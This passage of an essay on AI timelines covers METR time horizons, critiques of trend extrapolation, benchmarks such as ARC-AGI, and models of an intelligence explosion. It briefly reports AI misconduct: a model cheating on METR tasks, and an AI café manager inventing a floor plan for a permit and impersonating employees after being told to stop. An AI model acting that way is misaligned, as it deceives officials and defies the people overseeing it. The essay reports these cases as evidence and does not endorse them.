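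*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On 66 tasks, predictions of a model's accuracy were off by 3.56% on average using ordinary S-shaped curves, and by 1.99% using a neural network trained on other models' results. These errors are small enough for many engineering decisions. But the network's predictions don't rest on a theory of why abilities improve, and a low average error on existing tests is weak evidence about work that no model can do yet.

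The closest thing to a rule connecting error and ability is a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, described in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They found that models with the same prediction error have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design, if they were trained on the same data. That condition fails over several years because developers change the data and add reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. OpenAI has nonetheless proposed tracking AI progress by its base models' perplexity, another way of expressing L, according to thezvi's blog newsletter *AI #197*.

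### Measuring ability in hours

METR measures ability more directly. Its time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This measures the difficulty of the tasks, and the AI itself usually finishes them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Researchers estimate the length of the rest. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve

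p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

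In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons rise from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the task set. On the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

By March 2026 the longest horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how easily that figure changes. Dropping the tasks that METR had made public cut it to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's score had improved. This happened because occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches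 50% success at a longer task length.

More long tasks would constrain the curve better, but METR had few. None of its roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 that took eight hours or more. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this task set. The next month METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different horizons, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

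On 20 November, METR released results on a much longer set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a press account that relies on The Information, reports a time horizon of about a work week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The trend therefore seems to continue on tasks that a computer can check, though *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports weaker results on tasks that need judgement.

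### From 12 hours to a work year

If the horizon doubles every d days, it grows from h hours to H hours in d × log2(H/h) days. Starting from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, this gives:

| Task length | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| A work month (167 hours) | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| A work year (2,000 hours) | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 3.1 years | 6.8 years |

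Counting from February 2026, when METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart, the horizon would reach a work year around the end of 2027 at the fast rate and in early 2030 at the slow one. GPT-6 Astra, released about seven months after Opus 4.6, offers a rough check. The fast rate implies a horizon of about 60 hours by then, and the slow rate about 25. Astra's horizon of about a work week falls between them, although the two models were measured on different tasks.

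When growth is exponential, even large measurement errors seem to have little effect on forecast dates. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours, every date in the table would be only two to five months later. The difference between 11.3 and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would shift the dates by 1.1 to 2.5 years. A career is about 480 times as long as a work month, but horizons would grow from a month to a career in only 2.2 to 4.8 years.

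No theory specifies how long a task an AI system must be able to complete to count as human-level. A system that could do any month-long task might manage a ten-year project by dividing it up, as companies do. Or it might fail because it could not learn from the first year. METR's data on task length are consistent with both outcomes.

The chart also measures something easier than what most people mean by human-level. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, and Wiblin thinks it plausible that someone who knows the software well could sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. Correcting for that would add 0.8 to 1.8 years. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would add about the same, because Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons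 for the slowest kinds of work lag by three orders of magnitude, that adds another 2.4 to 5.3 years.

A forecaster who made all three corrections, and assumed that every horizon grows at the same rate, would predict a horizon of one work year in about 2032 at the fast rate and 2039 at the slow one. The same measurements gave 2027 and 2030 before the corrections. The method gives no date for work on which AI isn't improving at the measured rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's data that horizons on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolation implied.

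Kokotajlo's forecast shows how much extending a trend depends on judgement. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years, but he lowered the requirement to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut removes about 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about 5 months at the fast rate and 10 months at the slow one.

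Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and this probably mattered more. On a plain exponential from 1 hour 10 minutes to three work years, the shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by about 18 months. With both changes, a plain exponential still does not reach one work year until September 2029. His new median was mid-2028, so something else in his model must explain the gap of more than a year, presumably the assumption that progress will speed up.

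### The shape of the curve

That assumption was already controversial in 2025, when Kokotajlo's group published the scenario *AI 2027* with a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version of the model extended METR's trend with a faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

If the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The projected horizon becomes infinite at that point and passes any finite requirement before it. Starting from 12 hours, the horizon reaches a work year after about 22 months, compared with 30 if every doubling takes 4 months.

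The forecast also depends little on how capable AI is now, and mostly on the curve that the forecaster chose. If today's best AI had a horizon of 12 seconds instead of 12 hours, a plain exponential would reach a horizon of one work year almost four years later, and the steeper curve would reach it 13 months later.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) criticized the model at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response, says that much of the critique concerns this curve and the lack of justification for it. Its writer had already set the probability of faster-than-exponential growth to about zero when trying out the forecast's code.

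One argument for expecting the trend to steepen is that AI able to do everything people can do, however long it takes, would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential never reaches. If such AI is ever going to exist, the curve must eventually bend upwards, but this argument doesn't show when the bend would begin or how sharp it would be. Past data gave little support for an early bend. When METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

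The forecasters replied that their model was imperfect but the least bad available, and that publishing it gave critics something specific to improve on. Lifland had released a revised version shortly before the critique appeared, and titotal acknowledged that it addressed some of the objections but not most. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests that much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked for too much.

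titotal had the better case about the curve itself, because even the best available model can get its answer mainly from an assumption that nobody can check. Critics who prefer a plain exponential have a similar problem, since they also assume a shape. The same data points fit three views. The fall in doubling time from 196 days to 89 could be the start of a steepening curve, or a single change of pace when developers began training models to reason at length. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so fast.

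The group has since replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time, so a slowdown in investment moves the predicted dates later. This is an improvement, but Lifland and colleagues conceded in August 2026 that people still disagree strongly about how steep the curve should be, and that this choice can change the predictions vastly.

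They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how fast uplift minus one is doubling and extend that trend to the level they expect from an automated coder. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus one is 0.5, and three doublings would take it to 4, which means engineers working five times as fast. Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about than task length is, but it is harder to measure, and the level at which a company could do without its engineers is still a guess.

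### Why extrapolation has done well anyway

Despite these weaknesses, people who extended the trends have recently made more accurate forecasts than people who argued that a plateau was imminent. The broadest evidence is the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of 40 benchmarks that Wiblin cited. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The series can also continue after models reach the top of a benchmark, which Sarma and colleagues note often happens within two years.

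In Wiblin's account, which runs from 2022 to July 2026, the index rose steadily before and after its speed-up in September 2024. Progress never stalled, though people predicted throughout that it was about to. In October 2025 the common view in the industry was that AI agents would stay unreliable until somebody made a major advance, such as models that keep learning on the job. Two months later, programmers were handing whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had made such an advance. Developers had used more data and computation, and the models made fewer mistakes at each step.

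Extrapolation may have succeeded because an index like this averages over many tests and many small improvements, so one disappointing technique makes little difference to the total. A sceptic who predicts a plateau has to be right both that an obstacle exists and that developers won't find a way around it. These points don't show that the trend will last until human-level AI, especially if reaching that level requires an ability that no benchmark in the index measures.

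The Pareto formula that Fallenstein and Mennen recommended for forecasting AGI gives a rough estimate of how long a trend will last, since that is also a forecast about an unknown rate. With the parameter a set to 1, a trend that has held for three years has a 60% chance of holding for two more, and one that has held for eight years has an 80% chance. Extrapolating METR's fast trend to tasks that take a person a work year is therefore reasonable but far from safe. To reach 2050, any current trend would have to last many times longer than it has so far.

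Trends can also accelerate. METR spent almost three months inside Anthropic in 2026, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's report of 5 November. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

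Wiblin had read the same index differently in July, when he had only released models to go by. He saw one jump, when Anthropic trained a much larger model called Mythos, then a return to the old pace. That reading was reasonable at the time, because the acceleration becomes clear only once unreleased models are included, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The new slope moved forecasts much earlier. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in his group, gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

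## Whether present methods lack something essential

Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive in 2027 or 2028 assume that present methods can produce it, or can produce AI capable of doing the remaining work itself. Many well-known researchers doubt this, and vague definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

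### From Amodei to LeCun

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the best-known defender of the view that scaling and refinement are enough. He has long argued that AI improves mainly with more computation and data, and that clever design matters much less. In January 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he said that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, which means by January 2028. He still seems to expect rapid progress, since by September 2026 he was calling on companies to slow down for fear of losing control of their models.

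The case for this view rests mostly on the record of people who predicted it would prove wrong. Wiblin quotes a more cautious point made in March by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government. Christiano wrote that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon, and that timelines of one to four years fit existing trends. Someone can accept both claims and still think present methods lack an essential idea.

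Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an April Y Combinator interview that present methods might lack one or two big ideas, or might need only incremental improvements. He was confident that the main components of today's systems would be part of AGI, but he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, consistency and some aspects of memory as unsolved. He told Big Technology that better memory would mean storing only what is important, as the brain does.

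Hassabis has changed his date much more than his list. In January he put AGI five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. A few months later he said 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. The late end of his range moved about seven years earlier in nine months. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes this partly to progress with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It adds that Hassabis had admitted using urgent language partly to make governments and the public take the subject more seriously.

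The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed the change and, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026), sided with Hassabis's January statement that AI was nowhere near the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso. Marcus shares Hassabis's definition of AGI, which requires every human cognitive ability, but says AGI isn't close and won't arrive this decade.

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI, because he considers large language models a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). He repeated in Paris in September that they are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence”*, 2026). His alternative, JEPA, is meant to build an internal representation of its surroundings and predict how they will change,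 whereas a language model predicts the next word.

If LeCun's world models worked within a few years, human-level AI could arrive as soon as Hassabis expects, though by a different route. Marcus and Hassabis agree about much of what is missing but disagree about how fast researchers will supply it. This partly supports *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), which argues that disputes over whether AGI will transform society depend more on beliefs about how technology develops than on technical facts. Money may matter too, since Amodei, Hassabis and LeCun all have companies that depend on their being right.

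### The AAAI survey

The figure people most often quote against scaling comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI (2025) survey received 475 responses and was part of a study that 24 researchers carried out between summer 2024 and spring 2025. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so most were outside the companies that build the largest models. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people.

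Press accounts changed the question. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes it as about large language models, but "current AI approaches" covers more. The question is also narrower than the sufficiency question, because it is about scaling up and does not specify whether refinements count. Hassabis could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2029. The responses are good evidence that academics in early 2025 thought bigger versions of the same systems would fall short, but they give little indication of how long the remaining work would take.

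In the same survey, 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. That view now looks weaker, because the OpenAI model that disproved the geometry conjecture was an ordinary language model working without mathematical software, and mathematics is where symbolic techniques should help most.

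### Barriers and tests

Critics have been more useful when they named a specific ability that they said present methods could not achieve. François Chollet, a computer scientist, pointed to solving unfamiliar puzzles. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, pointed to learning on the job. The table compares these and other claims with results so far.

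| Claimed barrier | Who and when | Proposed test | Result by late 2026 | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar puzzles | Chollet, 2019 | ARC-AGI, versions 1 to 3 | 98% on version 1; on version 3, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider's | Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar work |
| Compounding errors | LeCun, 2023 | Tasks with very many steps | AI often finishes day-long programming tasks | Tasks where mistakes are hard to notice |
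| Learning on the job | Patel and Karpathy, 2025 | Getting better at one job over months | No agreed test; AI managers repeat mistakes | Whether written notes can replace it |
| World models | LeCun, 2022 | Everyday physics; robots | Chatbots answer simple physics questions; robots lag far behind people | Whether text and video are enough |
| Learning from few examples | LeCun and others | Gaining a skill from as little data as a person | Possible within a prompt; training still takes trillions of words | Skills for which little data exists |
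| Original insight | Hassabis, 2026 | Rediscovering relativity from earlier physics | No known pass | Whether old texts hold enough data for a fair test |

Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is skill at learning new things, so a test of it must contain problems nobody has practised. Each of his ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Most people find them easy, but language models did very badly for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 at enormous expense. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

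The foundation released a harder second version in March 2025. Leading models scored below 5% at the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% eleven months later. The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The foundation reports that the best model scored 0.5% at release, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

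Astra scored its 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes back its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models. But the model was the same both times, so many of its failures with the standard harness probably came from losing track of what it had seen rather than from an inability to work out the rules. Memory is one of the gaps Hassabis lists, and here engineers got around the problem without changing the model.

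Chollet can fairly say that scaling alone did not solve his first puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and he called the result a breakthrough. Whether an idea had been missing until then depends on whether that training counts as a new idea or a refinement. Hassabis's forecast is ambiguous in the same way, because it may be clear only afterwards, if at all, whether an advance was a big idea or an incremental improvement.

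### Errors in long tasks

LeCun argued in 2023 that small errors would defeat language models on anything long. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and never recovers, its chance of completing n steps correctly is

(1 − e)^n.

A model with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000. This is why some of Patel's guests thought AI would have to become a hundred times more reliable before it could do significant jobs.

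The formula also shows how steady improvement could be enough. A model with a 1% error rate per step has even odds of completing 69 steps, and cutting the rate to 0.1% raises that to 693. Catching and correcting nine out of ten mistakes has the same effect as making a tenth as many. This is easier in programming than in most work, because a crash immediately reveals that something is wrong.

Random slips can't be the whole problem, though, because a model fails some tasks at its time horizon every time, as GPT-5's results showed. If slips were the only cause, it would have roughly even odds on every task at that length. It must lack something that the tasks it always fails require, perhaps a skill that more training would supply or one that present methods cannot teach.

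### Learning on the job and from few examples

Patel argues that people become useful at work by remembering corrections and learning how things are done, while a language model starts every session from scratch. In June 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. Karpathy made a similar complaint that October.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can still use what is in its prompt, including notes from earlier sessions, but nobody knows how far this can replace real learning. An employee who forgot everything overnight but left excellent notes might do well as a tax adviser and badly as a negotiator, because much of what a negotiator learns is hard to write down.

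Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports LeCun's estimate that a typical model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at 12 hours a day. By that measure, models seem to learn very inefficiently. But LeCun also says that a four-year-old has taken in more raw data through sight and touch than the largest model has received in training, which suggests that children learn from a different kind of data rather than from less of it. Blind children also learn to talk and reason, however, so the volume of visual data can't be essential.

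Models can already learn from a few examples within a prompt, as the ARC puzzles require. Training them takes a lot of data, and this need holds AI back mainly where data is scarce. For example, the internet has many computer programs but far fewer detailed records of a shop manager's daily decisions and their results.

### World models and insight

In 2022 LeCun gave an example of what he thought text could not teach: if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He said no text explains this, so no language model would learn it, however large. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly.

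That result refutes the example, but LeCun's broader claim could still be true. In its chapter on robots, the AAAI panel agrees with him that text leaves out much of the common sense people get from acting in the world. The panel also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning cause and effect, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle so far to human-level robots. In January Hassabis still thought robots were a long way from matching human physical skill. A forecast about remote office work could leave out physical skill, unless that work also turns out to require the understanding people gain from handling things.

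Hassabis's own test of insight, as Free Press Journal describes it, is to train a system on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) gives another version, with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A pass would be impressive, but a failure might only mean that the system was poorly trained, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on.

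### The winter of 2025–26

In October 2025, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. In December, after trying new ones, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer" and compared them to a powerful alien tool. Tens of thousands of other programmers were also impressed. Some posted whole games and apps that Claude had built over 10 or 20 hours from a single short prompt.

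This was a fairly direct test of the claim that useful agents would need continual learning, world models or some other major advance. The claim apparently failed, since Wiblin could find no such advance that winter. But outsiders don't know exactly how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5, so the company may have made such an advance without publishing it.

Programming was also the most favourable case, because AI companies had put more effort into it than into any other skill and a computer can check much of the work. Karpathy changed his mind about his own profession, which does not mean he decided that AI no longer needs to learn on the job. A forecaster should conclude that some important work does not require the missing abilities, and perhaps be more suspicious of the next claim that progress must wait for them. After all the evidence of early 2026, Wiblin's own timeline became about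 one year shorter, a modest change compared with the decades that separate optimists from sceptics.

### Messy work

AI does much better on carefully defined tasks than on loosely defined ones. OpenAI's GDPval tests it on well-specified computer tasks in 44 professions, written by people with at least 14 years' experience. In September 2025 the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. AI systems did the later grading, which may have inflated the margin, but the improvement is probably real, because less than a year earlier AI graders had also preferred the human answers.

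In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500, and tries to make as much money as it can. Models used to finish with about $1,000 and now finish with about $10,000, but the test's designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The models tend not to consider which strategy would earn the most. Some recent models also earn less because their developers trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics, so a low score doesn't always indicate low ability.

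In the AI Village, models work on real projects over the internet. They have raised $2,000 for charity, sold $200 of merchandise and attracted 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. Earlier models often lost track of their tasks, and people had to step in. Newer models keep track better but spend far too long planning.

Andon Labs went further and put AI in charge of two real businesses. At a café in Stockholm, the AI manager hired two baristas and arranged electricity and broadband. The café sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and it invented a floor plan for a permit application. It also impersonated an employee while seeking an alcohol licence and, when told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. The other business, a shop in San Francisco, saw its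 balance fall from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent.

These businesses are weak evidence about how far AI is from human level, because there are only two of them, nobody ran similar ones with human managers for comparison, and most new cafés fail anyway. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the losses. The shop's manager handled daily operations fairly well but did almost no work on long-term strategy, the part of the job where feedback comes slowest.

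AA-Briefcase, released in mid-2026, is closer to a standard test. It gives models a month of work in fields such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files and clients who want different things. The best model, Claude Fable 5, completed a task in full only about 3% of the time. That figure may make the remaining gap look larger than it is. If a task had 50 independent requirements and a model met each one 93% of the time, it would meet them all in about 3% of attempts. If it met each one 99% of the time, it would meet them all in about 60% of attempts.

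### Transfer from checkable tasks

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks where a program can test each answer. This method is much harder to use for training AI to run a café, because the effects of a decision may take months to appear, and even then it may be unclear whether the decision was right.

Present methods might still be enough if practice on checkable problems also teaches a model to plan, notice mistakes and set priorities in other work. If it doesn't, AI could become superhuman at programming but stay mediocre at management for years. Suppose AI can now handle messy tasks that take a person an hour. If that length doubles every four months, as it roughly has for programming tasks, AI will handle messy tasks that take a person a month of work in about two and a half years. At half that rate it will take five years,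 and at a tenth of the rate almost 25.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models that had extra training in reasoning, and found that most of those that improved at mathematics did not improve much in other subjects. But in a controlled experiment, a model trained on mathematics through reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while one trained to copy worked solutions often got worse in them. The reinforcement learning result gives some support to the view that present methods suffice. However, most of the other subjects were also tested with questions that had checkable answers, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the gains extend to work without such answers.

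The gains on GDPval also look like transfer, since much professional work has no single right answer. But companies may have trained their models directly on similar tasks, using experts or other models as graders, in which case little of the gain would come from practice on code. Wiblin knows of no published work that measures the transfer to uncheckable work, though he suspects the companies know more from their own experiments. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model further on programming, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same business to run.

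### What a pass or a failure shows

Failure on a new test is weak evidence that an idea is missing. In March, a score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 could have been cited as proof that models cannot explore an unfamiliar world, but by September that conclusion would have looked clearly wrong. A failure is stronger evidence if it lasts while other abilities keep improving. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that an idea is missing, and thinks AI managers have an 80% chance of still losing money in 2029 if one is missing and a 20% chance if not. If the managers are still losing money then, the forecaster should raise the 30% to 63%.

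Passing a test shows that the tested ability did not require whatever critics said was missing. It is weaker evidence about other abilities, especially when companies have trained for the test. If models had a 90% chance of passing with no idea missing and a 60% chance with one missing, a pass lowers the forecaster's probability that an idea is missing only from 30% to 22%. If the chance of passing with an idea missing were just 10%, a pass would lower that probability to about 5%. Puzzles and programming tests are probably closer to the first case, while an AI running a business profitably for a year, with no human help and no special training for it, would be closer to the second.

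If the chance that present methods lack an essential idea is above 10%, the late end of a forecast's 80% interval can depend on how long people take to find that idea. Lowering that chance from 30% to below 10% takes evidence about four times as likely if nothing is missing as if something is. The success of coding agents may not be that strong as evidence, because programming is the work where a system without the missing idea was most likely to succeed anyway.

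## Whether AI can speed up its own development

A missing idea matters less if AI can find it. AI that took over AI research might also set off the singularity. Forecasting when the singularity will happen therefore requires knowing when AI will take over the research and how the pace will change afterwards. Published estimates of how long software would then take to become a thousand times as efficient range from a year or less to more than ten years.

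### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

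The argument shows at most that machines would keep improving, not that each improvement would come sooner than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research has to wait for something AI cannot supply.

### The simplest model

Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same computers can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest improvements have gone, so the next doubling takes more research. If r is the returns to research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and a workforce twice as large does it. Each doubling therefore takes

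2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Date the doublings converge on |
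|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 years | 13 years | None |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 2.5 years | None |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months | 27 months |
| 1.9 | 5 days | 10 months | 11 months |

With r at 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 27 months, but the model breaks down before then, so that date is not a forecast. The 40th doubling would take about a day, and by then software would be a trillion times as efficient as at the start. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single training run can now take three months or more. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits.

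Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes AI ability would actually become infinite. He compares this infinity to singularities in physics, which physicists take as a sign that something missing from their model must take over before that point. He also shows that, however large each improvement is, ability never becomes infinite on any date unless the generation time, the time it takes an AI system to build its successor, shrinks towards zero.

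Progress could still be faster than exponential for a long time. If each generation took at least a month and only doubled efficiency, the r = 1.2 case would follow the table for about a year and a half, and then efficiency would double every month, which most people would probably still call a singularity.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two intervals include values above and below 1, so the data cannot distinguish acceleration from slowdown in those fields.

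The data are also indirect. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in each field. They measured results by how much computation it took to train a model to a given level, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computation needed to run one, which may improve at a different rate. Computing power also grew quickly throughout the period, and some improvements, like the transformer, helped mainly large models, so r may be lower when the hardware stays fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

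Chan and colleagues average the three estimates and calculate that progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. This result also depends on λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, and the simplest model sets λ to 1.

The averages that Chan and colleagues use imply a λ of 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to believe. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the 17 months become 23 if λ is 1 and 44 if λ is 0.5. So even a forecaster who knew r exactly could be wrong by two years about how soon the acceleration would become dramatic.

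A single r may also be the wrong thing to estimate, because it treats enough mediocre researchers as equal to a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates the returns on capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from the returns on efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of computation on those tasks. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that people still have to do would hold up research, and more capable AI without better efficiency would spread the same computers over more tasks.

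Tadepalli estimates the capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), partly from METR's time horizons, and the efficiency returns at 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. That share is zero when the rate of efficiency progress is in the bottom fifth of its range and 85% when it is in the top fifth. Existing data cannot narrow this range, since published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten.

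### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI systems doing AI research would need computers both to run on and to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. Those AI researchers would have to share the chips that now run experiments for a few thousand people.

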